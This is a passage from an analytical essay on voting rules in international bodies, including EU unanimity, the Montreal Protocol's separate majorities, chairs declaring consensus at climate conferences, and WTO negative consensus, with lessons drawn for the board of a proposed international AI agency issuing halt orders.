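Orbán used one more large veto, against a €90 billion loan to Ukraine. In December 2025 he let the other leaders agree on the loan in return for an exemption from its costs, but it also required a unanimous change to the EU's budget rules, and Hungary was blocking it in March 2026 (Heinz, 2026). Orbán lost the election in April, and his successor, Péter Magyar, attended his first EU summit in June, which Euronews' *Magyar's EU summit debut signals Hungarian reset after change of guard* (2026) presented as a reset in Hungary's relations with the EU.

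A change of government in Hungary removed the most frequent user of the veto, but other member states could still use it. EUmatrix had warned before the election that Slovakia and Czechia were forming a bloc with Hungary. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Orban Is Gone. Now the EU Unanimity Rule Should Go Too* (2026) argued for ending unanimity in foreign policy while the chance existed. It recalled that in 2022 the other 26 states had to present a UN resolution on monitoring human rights in Russia by themselves, because Hungary would not let the EU lead it.

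Eleven governments, including France, Germany and Spain, made a more cautious proposal in September. In a letter to the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, they asked colleagues to stop linking foreign policy to unrelated disputes and to explore what the existing treaties allow, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. They also wanted more "constructive abstention", which lets a government decline to apply a decision while accepting that it binds the EU. Abstentions block the decision only if the abstaining states make up at least a third of the members and a third of the population.

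Germany led the campaign, and smaller countries were uneasy about it. Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux* reported that some of them regard unanimity as a possible lifeline. Malta's objection to a sanctions decision counts for as much as Germany's under unanimity, but it would matter only in a close vote under the double majority.

Ending the veto would itself require all 27 governments to agree (Euronews, 2026). The eleven governments that signed the letter represent about 62% of the EU's population but well under half of its member states, so they could not have passed the change even under qualified majority voting.

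## Can separate majorities protect both rich and poor countries?

Where the EU requires unanimity, Malta can block a decision that the other 26 members support. Separate majorities give a country weaker protection. Under this rule, a treaty sorts its members into groups with different interests and requires a majority in each, so a group can block a decision but a single member normally cannot. The best-known example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans.

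### How the Montreal Protocol changed its rule

The members of the Protocol can tighten the limits on a listed chemical through an "adjustment". The original rule, in Official Journal of the European Communities' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), required them to seek consensus first. If that failed, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, who together had to account for at least half of total consumption of the chemicals. The United States and the European Community each consumed roughly 30% of the world total, so together they could block any adjustment. Developing countries consumed less than a fifth, so the consumption test gave them little protection.

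China and India stayed out at first, largely because they wanted money and technology to help them switch to substitutes. In London in June 1990, the members offered both. Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) set up the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra compliance costs, and replaced the consumption test with separate majorities. An adjustment now needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including majorities of both the developing countries and the other members that vote. Decisions about the Fund follow the same rule. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

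Adjustments bind every member, including those that voted no, and normally take effect six months after the UN notifies governments. No parliament has to ratify them. In 1995, the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* changed one figure from 3.1 to 2.8 in the formula that limits HCFCs, a temporary replacement for CFCs. A government that cannot accept an adjustment can leave the treaty on a year's notice, but the remaining members must then stop trading the controlled chemicals with it. Since almost every state belongs, it would have almost nobody to buy from. In Maggi and Morelli's model, outvoted governments obey only if they face this kind of penalty.

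Requiring a majority in each group helped to bring poor countries into the treaty, but it now mainly protects rich ones. About 147 members now count as developing countries and about 50 do not. If all 197 vote, an adjustment needs 132 votes. Even if every richer state votes yes, the other 82 votes must come from developing countries, and 82 is already a majority of them. The developing countries' test therefore adds nothing when everyone votes. The same is true whenever they outnumber the others by more than two to one. Without the richer states' test, 132 developing countries could set the Fund's budget alone, but the test means they also need the votes of 26 of the 50 states that would have to pay.

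### A vote that nobody has forced

The members have never used this voting rule. They came close to a vote in 2026, over a committee seat rather than chemicals, and Ozone Secretariat's *OEWG48* (2026) then called voting "unprecedented in the 40 year history of the Montreal Protocol". The Eastern European group could not agree on who should take its seat on the committee that examines breaches of the treaty. Czechia nominated itself in November 2025, Russia objected, and the meeting ran past midnight without a result (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025). Russia later nominated itself too.

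The members avoided a vote, but the dispute kept the ten-member committee idle for about eight months because it could not meet until all its seats were full, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026). The group eventually agreed on Azerbaijan. UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) records that the members then elected all five new committee members by acclamation in a 50-minute meeting.

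Consensus has not stopped the members from punishing a fellow member. At the same November 2025 meeting, they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs because it had repeatedly exceeded its limits.

In practice, the Montreal Protocol's members have sought consensus, which has been stricter than the written rule. Companies replaced HCFCs with HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009, Micronesia and others proposed that the Protocol cover HFCs. According to IISD, an institute that reports on environmental talks, India, China, Brazil, Cuba and others still objected in 2012 that HFCs were outside the treaty's scope, and the members could not even agree to set up a negotiating group. They adopted the change only in 2016, in Kigali.

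Two-thirds of the Montreal Protocol's members could in principle have adopted the Kigali Amendment sooner. But adding a new chemical requires an amendment, and unlike an adjustment, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Outvoting India and China would have achieved little if they had then declined to ratify. The delay led to wide participation, with 173 members having ratified by July 2026. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Still, several more years of growing HFC use was a real drawback, and a government with urgent evidence about a dangerous AI model could not wait that long.

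Nobody has tested the separate majorities in a vote, so it is hard to say how much they contributed to the Protocol's success. Affordable substitutes, the Fund's money and the threat of trade bans probably mattered more. But the rule did assure developing countries, many of which had not yet joined, that rich countries could not rewrite their obligations alone.

### A group can refuse, but it cannot make others pay

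The London Amendment also gave developing countries a way to put pressure on donors. It states that compliance by developing countries will depend on the money and technology they receive. If one of them reports that it cannot comply because this help has been inadequate, the other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to discuss its case.

Even so, the donors decide how much to give. In 2026 a panel of experts estimated that developing countries would need between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion from the Fund for 2027–2029. In November the members settled on $695 million, the Ozone Secretariat reported, and $335 million of that was left over from earlier years. The estimate may have been too high, since much of the previous budget of nearly $1 billion had gone unspent. But if the developing countries had rejected the offer, the default would have been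 no new money.

The Fund's 14-member Executive Committee has seven members from each side, and every donor has one vote however much it pays. The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in poorer countries, gives large donors more power. If its Council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of countries that have provided 60% of all contributions. Developing countries can block a decision because there are many of them, and a few large donors can block one because they supply most of the money.

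### Miners, exporters and importers

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, divides its 36-member Council by economic interest. Four large consumers of the minerals form one "chamber", four large investors in seabed mining form another, and four exporters of the same minerals form a third. The Council's developing countries, apart from any in those three groups, make up the fourth. If consensus fails, most substantive decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast and fall if a majority in any chamber opposes them. Three of the four investors can therefore block a decision, but two cannot. (Applications to mine follow a reverse rule.)

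The United States never joined the International Seabed Authority. Forethought attributes this to the US demand for weighted voting, but that is at best part of the explanation. A 1994 agreement revised the Authority's rules to meet American objections and reserved a seat among the mineral-consuming countries on its Council for the country with the largest economy. The Clinton administration signed the agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it. Protecting countries as a group may therefore be enough to satisfy a country's negotiators but not its legislature.

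Commodity agreements combine separate majorities with weighted votes. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1983, exporting countries shared 1,000 votes and importing countries shared another 1,000, mostly in proportion to how much coffee they traded. Major decisions needed two-thirds of the votes in each group. No country could hold more than 400 votes, but 334 were enough to block a decision, so a very large trader could come close to a veto. To deal with this, the agreement allowed repeated votes. If three or fewer countries on one side defeated a proposal, the Council could vote again within 48 hours. If two or fewer defeated it in the second vote, the Council could hold a third within another 24 hours. In the third vote, a single exporter or importer could no longer block the proposal.

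This procedure could overcome a lone objector but not a deep division among the exporters. The agreement divided its members into exporters and importers, but much of the dispute in 1989 was among exporters. Brazil refused to give up part of its export quota, while Central American producers, with US support, wanted to sell more of their milder coffee. The Council suspended the quotas in July, and coffee prices fell sharply.

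### One large shareholder

Weighted voting without separate majorities can give one country a veto, as it does at the IMF. Changing quotas or the founding agreement requires 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%. Amendments to the agreement originally needed only 80%. In the 1970s, when the United States expected its share to drop below the 20% needed to block them, governments raised the threshold to 85%, which preserved its veto.

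The US veto at the IMF delayed a reform that members agreed in 2010, which doubled their quotas and shifted votes towards China and other emerging economies. The change took effect only in January 2016, because the US Congress did not approve it until December 2015. But the United States cannot block an ordinary loan by itself, since loans need only a simple majority of the votes cast. An organisation with weighted voting can therefore confine a powerful member's veto to questions about the organisation's structure.

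Intelsat, the satellite organisation, tried to give its other members some power over the United States, which could have built the system alone. In 1964 the United States held 61% of the votes, European countries 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan together 8.5%. Under the interim agreements, the United States first needed 12.5 percentage points of votes from other members, but after 60 days it needed only 8.5. The vote shares explain this change, since Canada, Australia and Japan together had too few votes to meet the first threshold but exactly enough to meet the second.

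The lower figure applied to choices about satellite design, budgets, contracts and launches. The Europeans could use the two months to bargain, for instance over contracts for their own firms, but after that they could block a decision only if Canada, Australia or Japan sided with them. The United States accepted a delay in return for certainty about when it would end. Forethought notes that the lower figure covered only some of the 14 kinds of important decision, so the Europeans kept their protection on others, such as what to charge users.

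The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, went further. They capped the American share at 40% and let the Board take a substantive decision with either two-thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three members, however many votes those three held. The United States therefore needed at least three other members to block a decision. Intelsat has since become the model for a proposed international project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches human abilities across most tasks.

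### Drawing groups for an AI agency: an analysis

No AI agency has used separate majorities, so we can only infer their likely effects. The obvious groups would be countries that own large amounts of computing power, countries that supply advanced chips or the machines to make them, and everyone else. Suppose the 35-member board has five compute owners, five chip suppliers and 25 other states, and an order needs two-thirds of all votes cast and a majority of the votes cast in each group. In the halt case, 20 members vote yes, 5 vote no and 10 abstain. If three of the five opponents are compute owners, the order fails even though 80% of all votes cast are in favour.

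The number of members needed to block a decision would depend heavily on the size of each group. It also depends on whether a majority of the group must support the decision, as in the Montreal Protocol, or merely not oppose it, as at the Seabed Authority. The figures below assume that everyone votes.

| Members in the group | Opponents needed to block if a majority must support | Opponents needed to block if a majority must not oppose |
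|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |

If the only compute owners were the United States and China, the Montreal version would give each of them a veto. Under the Seabed version, neither could block a decision alone, so an order against one could pass if the other did not oppose it. Adding more countries to the group would remove the single-country vetoes, which would give the two countries whose cooperation matters most less reason to join.

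A larger group might also fail to protect the country that needed it. Suppose the compute owners are the United States, China, Japan, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, and the United States wants to halt a Chinese company on a pretext. China has one vote in five, and the other three governments all have close ties to Washington. The group majority would not protect China, for much the same reason that dividing countries into sellers and buyers did not settle the coffee producers' quarrel. Separate majorities worked better for developing countries in the ozone talks because most of them wanted the same things, namely money, technology and more time.

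China might therefore prefer to sit with the other states, where it could expect more sympathy. It could cite the Montreal Protocol, which gives special terms to developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kg of the original chemicals per person. China qualifies despite its size. Measuring computing power per person would also favour China. The United States would probably insist on total computing power, which would put China among the owners. Both measures are defensible, and the choice between them could decide whether a halt order passes.

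The chip suppliers would be no easier to define. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but China would almost certainly refuse to let it take a seat as a state. Computing power is also hard to assign to one country. An American company may own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a customer in a third country, and any of the three countries could claim or disown the capacity. States would have reason to exaggerate their capacity if they wanted a seat among the owners, and to hide it if they feared inspection.

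If the agency's members had to settle these questions themselves, they could spend years on them. The Montreal Protocol's members have postponed a decision on whether Palestine counts as a developing country. In 2025 Kyrgyzstan, supported by Kazakhstan and Tajikistan, complained that some members of the Eastern European group were trying to exclude five Central Asian states after more than 30 years. IISD reported that the question was still open in mid-2026. A published formula and an independent body to apply it would reduce such disputes, but governments would have to agree on the formula without knowing how it would apply to every future case.

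The groups would also go out of date. Kuwait, a rich country, was elected to one of the developing countries' seats on the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee for 2026. In AI the problem would arise much faster, because better algorithms and cheaper chips let more countries train a model of a given ability each year. A group of compute owners fixed at the founding might soon omit countries able to build dangerous systems. The charter could recalculate membership every year, as the coffee agreement recalculated votes from recent trade. If membership changes instead needed every group's consent, the original owners could keep newcomers out to protect their own power to block.

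Intelsat's falling threshold, which gives strong protection for two months and then drops, makes sense for a testing standard or a contract, where delay does little harm. For a halt order, the threshold should rise instead. The agency could impose the halt at once by an ordinary majority, and would then need a majority in each group to keep it in force after 30 days. A company whose home government had few allies on the board could still lose a month of training to a false accusation, but a longer halt would need support from three groups with different interests.

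## Can a chair declare consensus when a country objects?

The Montreal Protocol's members can vote on adjustments, though they never have. At the UN climate talks, governments have no agreed way to vote on most decisions, so the chair has to judge whether a consensus exists. A president, usually from the host country, chairs each annual conference, or COP. At the end, the president looks for objections, says "Hearing no objections, it is so decided" and brings down the gavel. Global Observatory's *Chaos at COP* (2025) notes that past presidents have gavelled decisions through while ignoring desperate requests to speak.

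### What counts as an objection

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention defines consensus much as the WTO's founding agreement does, as "the absence of any formal objection", so a single objection prevents it. The Convention requires consensus for only a few sensitive decisions of the Seabed Authority's Council, such as rules for sharing mining revenue. Within 14 days of receiving a proposal that needs consensus, the Council's president must determine whether any member would formally object. If one would, the president has three days to set up a committee of at most nine members, which then has 14 days to look for a version that nobody opposes.

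The UN climate talks have no agreed definition of consensus. Depledge's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (2024) explains that a handbook for chairs treats consensus as the absence of stated objections, but governments have never settled whether one, two or three countries can stop a decision that all the others want. The secretariat's newer guide for chairs, UNFCCC (2025), comes with a warning that it "is not a legal instrument". Many negotiators expect an objecting country to record its disagreement and then let the decision pass. According to Global Observatory, nearly all of them agree that a single country's opposition does not break consensus.

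### Why the climate talks cannot vote

The 1992 climate convention left its members to adopt rules of procedure by consensus at their first conference, in Berlin in 1995. The secretariat's draft followed earlier treaties, and draft rule 42 allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste has a similar rule, according to a comparison by UNCCD, the UN's desertification convention. But Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters insisted on consensus, because a stronger treaty was likely to follow and they wanted to be able to block it. According to Depledge, American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies advised them, openly passing notes to delegates during meetings.

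The other obstacle was how to make financial decisions. Developing countries wanted to vote on them, while donors wanted consensus. A proposal to require majorities of both donors and recipients nearly settled the matter, but the United States and some EU countries refused it. The oil exporters then proposed a three-quarters vote on everything, including finance, on which the donors would always have been outvoted. Before the 1997 conference, UNFCCC still described views on the required majorities as "widely divergent". Governments have applied all the draft rules except rule 42 since 1995. The biodiversity convention has the same gap, since its members adopted every rule except the first paragraph of rule 40, according to CBD's *Rules of procedure for the Conference of the Parties*.

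One country can thus preserve the consensus requirement by blocking consensus on changing it. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico tried to get around this by proposing to add a voting rule to the climate convention itself. Members can amend the convention by a three-quarters majority, although an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The proposal never won enough support, and governments have not discussed it since 2018. Some vulnerable countries also had doubts. Scoop's *Mixed responses to PNG’s call for voting at Cancun* reported that when Papua New Guinea first called for voting, the Solomon Islands ambassador, Colin Beck, still thought consensus was the best way to reach agreement.

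### From six objectors to one

In Copenhagen in 2009, a group of leaders negotiated the Copenhagen Accord among themselves and brought it to the full conference. Six countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Tuvalu, openly opposed it, and the conference "took note" of the text rather than adopting it.

Much of the same content came back a year later in Cancún, and this time only Bolivia objected, explicitly and before the gavel fell. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister, who was presiding, replied that "consensus does not mean unanimity" and that one delegation had no right to a veto, then declared the Cancún Agreements adopted. Bolivia threatened to go to the International Court of Justice but never brought a case. The fall from six objectors to one helped, as did Mexico's year of open consultation, which had won Espinosa much goodwill among delegates.

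The 2012 climate conference in Doha was about to adopt an amendment extending the Kyoto Protocol's emission limits for rich countries until 2020. Russia, supported by Belarus and Ukraine, clearly asked for the floor, but the conference president, Al-Attiyah, brought down the gavel without calling on it. Although Russia is a powerful country, the others lost little by ignoring it because it had already declined to take on a new target. They could probably also have passed the amendment by a three-quarters vote. Russia retaliated in June 2013 by demanding a review of decision-making, which stopped one of the two main negotiating bodies from working for an entire session.

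At the biodiversity conference in Montreal in December 2022, the Democratic Republic of the Congo wanted a new fund, separate from the Global Environment Facility, and told the plenary that it could not support the text. Minutes later Huang Runqiu, China's environment minister, gavelled through the Kunming-Montreal framework, which includes a target of protecting 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030. Other African delegates protested. The convention's lawyer answered that the Congolese delegate had expressed a reservation without making a formal objection. The Congolese statement seems to have been an objection, but if only a formal objection can block consensus, a chair can disregard a delegate who opposes a text without using that term.

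At the 2024 climate talks in Baku, the president of the talks gavelled through a new goal of at least $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries, and India then rejected it. India complained that it had asked for the floor beforehand and that the president had ignored it, but the decision stood.

### The ruling in Belém

The Belém conference of November 2025 produced a ruling on late objections. A delegate who thinks the chair is breaking the rules can raise a point of order by holding both arms up in an inverted V, and the chair should deal with it at once. President André Corrêa do Lago of Brazil moved through the main texts with little pause. One of them set 59 indicators to measure how well the world is adapting to climate change. Experts had compiled a list of 100 over two years. The president's shorter version, which included some indicators the experts had not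 proposed, appeared a day before the conference adopted it without a vote.

According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025), Panama and Uruguay protested that they had signalled points of order before the gavel and that the president had not acknowledged them. Uruguay, which also spoke for Argentina, Ecuador and Paraguay, denied there had been a consensus. The EU said it could not accept the decision. Colombia, which wanted a text on cutting emissions to mention the transition away from fossil fuels, made a similar complaint about that text. Power Shift Africa's *Inside the Clash at COP30’s Closing Plenary* quotes the Colombian delegate as saying the country was not asking for the usual note in the report because "it's an objection".

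Corrêa do Lago suspended the meeting for more than an hour. He returned with the secretariat's answer that the decisions were adopted because he had gavelled them. He apologised for the missed points of order and promised more work on the indicators. Some observers had feared that undoing one decision would let governments challenge older ones. India agreed, a year after its own complaint in Baku, and warned that reopening gavelled decisions would set "a dangerous precedent", as ThePrint's *Belém COP30 ends with a flutter* reported.

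Declaring consensus preserved the text but did not end the dispute. Governments failed to agree on the indicators in June 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026). They then applied draft rule 16, which automatically moves unfinished business to the next session, as Power Shift Africa's *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?* explains. They did not adopt a further decision until November.

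Under the Belém ruling, a country must object before the chair declares consensus, and the chair decides when to do that. An objection made a second too late fails, and so does one made in time if the chair doesn't notice it.

### When objections hold

At the next climate conference, COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, President Murat Kurum had barely begun to introduce the main text, the Antalya Pact, when the EU asked for the floor. According to The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026), the EU, Norway, Panama, Vanuatu, Belize, the Marshall Islands and a few others objected, mostly because the pact did not call for a move away from fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) also lists the UK among those that rejected it. Kurum did not try to override them. "I understand that there is no agreement on this text," he said, according to Xinhua's *COP31 fails to reach consensus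 on Antalya Pact* (2026). The conference still adopted many other decisions.

The COP Observatory found that far fewer countries objected to the pact than the 130 that press reports placed behind the fossil fuel demand. Those 130 were said to have backed a letter. The named objectors come to 33, counting each EU member. If those 33 alone had voted no, 66 yes votes would have been enough to adopt the pact under the two-thirds option in draft rule 42. The pact might well have reached that figure. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, reported that many developing countries were willing to accept it despite its weak promises on finance. They wrote for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that blamed the EU for the collapse, but the African Group's own statement also offered support while objecting to specific parts.

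A voting rule would not necessarily help people who want faster climate action, though they often assume it would. Al Gore, the former American vice-president, called the lack of one "absurd, ridiculous and offensive" because it gives obstructionists more leverage. But in Antalya, a vote would probably have passed a text that the EU and several island states thought too weak. The conference there put off the agenda item on decision-making for another year.

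The plastics talks failed differently, because the chair did not try to declare consensus. The August 2025 session in Geneva ended without a treaty, as PINA's *Historic missed opportunity, plastic treaty talks end in Geneva with no deal* (2025) reported. Dozens of governments wanted limits on plastic production, which oil-producing states refused. The chair circulated two drafts in the last days, but neither had enough support for him to gavel it through. Governments were still divided over production limits on 5 December 2026, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. The new chair, Julio Cordano, has said a deal is possible when talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027 (CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026)). His latest draft seems to move towards the oil producers' position, and Ocean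 Conservancy's *A Gut Punch* condemned it for giving up on plastics reduction.

### What let a chair prevail

| Conference | Objectors | When they objected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen 2009 | Six countries | Before the gavel | Conference only took note |
| Cancún 2010 | Bolivia | Before the gavel | Decision stood |
| Doha 2012 | Russia, with Belarus and Ukraine | Ignored before the gavel | Decision stood |
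| Montreal 2022 | Democratic Republic of the Congo | Before the gavel, though not "formally" | Decision stood |
| Baku 2024 | India | After the gavel | Decision stood |
| Belém 2025 | Colombia, Panama, Uruguay, the EU and others | After the gavel, some having signalled before it | Decisions stood, with more talks on one |
| Geneva 2025 (plastics) | Large groups on both sides | While the text was still a draft | No treaty |
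| Antalya 2026 | The EU, the UK, Norway, Panama and others | Before the gavel | No pact |

When countries objected openly before the gavel, chairs declared consensus over the objection of one country, but not over those of six or 33. Three countries were enough to block a text in Katowice in 2018, when the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia refused to "welcome" a scientific report. In Belém, the chair declared consensus despite objections from several countries, but they got the floor only after the gavel.

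Numbers protect objectors more reliably than power does. Chairs ignored objections from Russia and India, while tiny Tuvalu was on the winning side in Copenhagen. Power matters more when an agreement would be worth little without the objector. Under the Antalya Pact, finance for adaptation was to triple by 2035, and the EU's governments would have had to supply much of the money. In Glasgow in 2021, negotiators changed a "phase-out" of coal to a "phase-down" at the last minute because China, India and South Africa objected, and these are three of the countries that burn the most coal.

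The texts also imposed few obligations on the countries that chairs overrode. The Doha Amendment bound only states that ratified it, and so did the Paris Agreement, which the French president of the 2015 conference gavelled through without acknowledging Nicaragua's request to speak. The other decisions carried no penalties, so Bolivia could ignore the Cancún Agreements and had little reason to leave the convention or sue.

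Eight cases are too few to separate these influences, and the sample is biased. Presidents normally hold a text back if they expect serious opposition, as Global Observatory explains, so the recorded attempts are mostly ones a president expected to succeed.

### If the decision were a shutdown order

For climate agreements, there is a good case for letting a chair declare consensus over an objection. Otherwise, Bolivia could have blocked the Cancún Agreements, which founded the Green Climate Fund, against the wishes of every other government present. But nobody knows in advance how much opposition is enough to prevent consensus. Depledge concluded that this ambiguity causes far more uncertainty and procedural dispute than a voting rule would. The chair who decides also has an interest in the result, since a host country wants its conference to succeed.

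The draft climate rules contain one check on the chair. A country can challenge the chair's ruling on a point of order, and a simple majority vote decides the challenge. No COP has held such a vote, but a subsidiary body did in 2013. Most delegations appear to have abstained, and the chair's ruling stood.

The right to challenge the chair's ruling would be a poor safeguard on an AI agency's board. Suppose the halt order requires consensus and the board splits as before, with 20 members in favour, 5 against and 10 abstaining. If the chair declares a consensus anyway and the five challenge the ruling, the 20 supporters can uphold it. The order then takes effect without the support of two-thirds of all members. A consensus rule could protect the accused company less than a written supermajority would if the chair is willing to overrule objections.

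Isolation would also be a less reliable sign of an unreasonable objection in an AI agency than in a climate negotiation. In climate talks, a lone objector is often a holdout, because everyone else has found the compromise tolerable. A government accused of hiding a dangerous model may stand alone whether or not the accusation is true, particularly if a powerful accuser has pressed the other members to stay silent. The chair could not tell from the government's isolation whether its objection was justified.

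An overridden government would fight a shutdown order much harder than Bolivia fought the Cancún Agreements. It could argue that the board had made no valid decision, and its company could argue the same in court. Other states would then have an excuse to keep supplying the company with chips. A recorded vote would at least settle whether an order existed, though it would not guarantee obedience.

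To keep an accused state from vetoing its own punishment, the charter can expressly exclude that state from the consensus. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted such a rule, known as "consensus minus one", in January 1992 and used it that year to suspend Yugoslavia. For other objections, the board could borrow the Law of the Sea procedure and shorten it from a month to a day. Members would file objections in writing by a fixed hour, the chair would have to read them out, and any objection would send the order to a vote with a stated threshold. The chair could still quickly declare consensus on reports and voluntary standards, which a dissenting government is free to ignore.

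## What happens when action goes ahead unless members vote to stop it?

At a climate conference, a country that opposes a decision has to object before the gavel falls and hope that the chair takes notice. Opponents have a harder task under a reverse rule, because the measure goes ahead unless they meet the high voting threshold that its supporters would normally have to meet.

If stopping a measure takes the votes of q of a board's n members, any n − q + 1 members can keep it in force by not voting against it. On a board of 35 with a two-thirds threshold, 12 members can keep an order in force, while an ordinary two-thirds rule would require 24 to pass it. Abstentions and absences help the measure under this rule, but they help its opponents under an ordinary rule that counts all members. With a simple majority, that is the main effect of the reversal, because it takes 18 votes either to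 pass an order or to stop one.

### Trade rulings that the loser cannot block

Before the WTO opened in 1995, governments settled trade disputes under the GATT, a 1947 agreement on tariffs. A panel of experts heard each complaint and wrote a report, which became binding only if the members adopted it by consensus. The losing government was one of those members, so it could block the ruling against it. Most losing governments let reports through because they expected to win other cases and wanted those rulings to count. But in 1993 and 1994 the European Community blocked two reports against its rules on banana imports.

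According to METI, Japan's trade ministry, WTO members now use negative consensus to set up a panel, adopt the report of a panel or of the appeal judges, and authorise the winner to retaliate if the loser does not comply. A defendant can delay a panel once, at the first meeting that considers the request. At the next meeting, the panel goes ahead unless every member present objects, including the government that asked for it. Rejecting a ruling would similarly require the winner to give up its own victory, and no ruling has ever been rejected that way.

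The banana dispute continued under the new rule. The Community lost again in 1997, and this time it could not block the ruling. In 1999 the WTO's members, also by negative consensus, authorised the United States to retaliate with tariffs on $191 million of trade a year. Yet the EU did not settle with the Latin American exporters until 2009. The new rule ended the argument over whether there was a valid ruling, but a large economy could still take more than a decade to comply.

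Governments wanted some protection against bad rulings if they could no longer block them, so they created the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges, three of whom heard each appeal. The reverse rule made these judges powerful because their rulings took effect even if the loser objected, whereas a GATT panel had to write a report that the loser would tolerate. WTO members can overrule the judges' reading of a trade agreement by a three-quarters vote (125 of 166 governments), but they have never done so.

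### The appointments that still needed consensus

Negative consensus applies only to the decisions on METI's list. The WTO's dispute rules require ordinary consensus for all other decisions, including appointing appeal judges to their four-year terms. One government could therefore block the appointment of appeal judges, even though it could not block their rulings.

The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body since 2017. It accuses the judges of exceeding their mandate and breaking procedural rules. RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* lists the ruling in Brazil's case against American cotton subsidies among those behind the complaint. As terms expired, the number of judges fell until only one remained on 11 December 2019, too few to hear a new appeal. That judge's term ended a year later.

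The American complaint has some merit. The judges often missed their 90-day deadline, and a government that thought they had invented an obligation had almost no way to correct them. Once rulings took effect automatically, blocking appointments was the strongest pressure a single member could apply. But by blocking them, the United States closed the court to everyone, including governments whose disputes were unrelated to its grievances.

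Some 130 members of the WTO have repeatedly proposed to start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. The United States refused for the 91st time in October 2025 (Knolle, 2025, *US blocks WTO proposal to fill Appellate Body vacancies for 91st time*) and for the 98th time on 23 June 2026 (Kanth, 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*). The 130 make up more than three-quarters of the membership, but they cannot simply outvote the United States, because a footnote in the WTO's founding agreement excludes decisions about disputes from the matters on which members may vote. Some trade lawyers have argued that the members could vote on the appointments anyway, in their general council. The members have not tried, perhaps because the United States might abandon the Appellate Body altogether if judges were appointed over its objections.

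### Appeals into the void

A member that loses a dispute can now block the panel's report by appealing, because the appeals court has no judges. Members may not adopt a report while an appeal is pending, and the appeal stays pending indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". It gives the loser back the veto it had under the GATT, although the rule on adopting reports has not changed.

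The United States has used the loophole itself. In February 2026 it appealed a panel's ruling on Inflation Reduction Act tax credits to the Appellate Body, in a case China had brought. That same week, it blocked the appointment of judges to that body for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

The losing side can also benefit from its right to appeal without using it. Taiwan won a panel ruling against India over tariffs on electronic goods, but the two governments have repeatedly asked for more time before the members consider it. The United States supported another extension in April 2026. According to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), it understood that members would still adopt the report by negative consensus if either side proposed it, unless one of them appealed first. If Taiwan asks for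 adoption, India can block it by appealing to an Appellate Body that has no members to hear the case, so Taiwan has reason to settle for less than it won.

In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up an interim substitute, the MPIA, under which they take appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. They agree in advance to treat the award as final, so the WTO's members do not need to adopt it. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, says the arrangement covers around 60% of world trade after more countries joined in 2026. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement cannot bind it.

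Some losing parties also still comply without appealing. In April 2026 the EU reported that it had amended a regulation to comply with a ruling in a dispute with Indonesia (EEAS, *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting*, 2026). Since the court closed, the loser has been able to choose whether a ruling binds it, unless both sides have accepted the interim arrangement.

Reform has made little progress. The WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, closed on 30 March 2026 without a general declaration or agreement on its main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* reported that a draft on reforming the organisation left substantive recommendations to the next conference. The chair's summary, quoted by Third World Network, put off work on dispute settlement until "conditions are ripe and all are ready to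 engage". Members can change the dispute rules only by consensus, so the United States can also block a reform that would end its power to block appointments.

### Inspections on demand

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest tool for investigating a suspected violation, goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. Article IX lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, including undeclared sites, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The requesting state sends its evidence to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time, and preparations begin as soon as the Director-General finds the paperwork in order.

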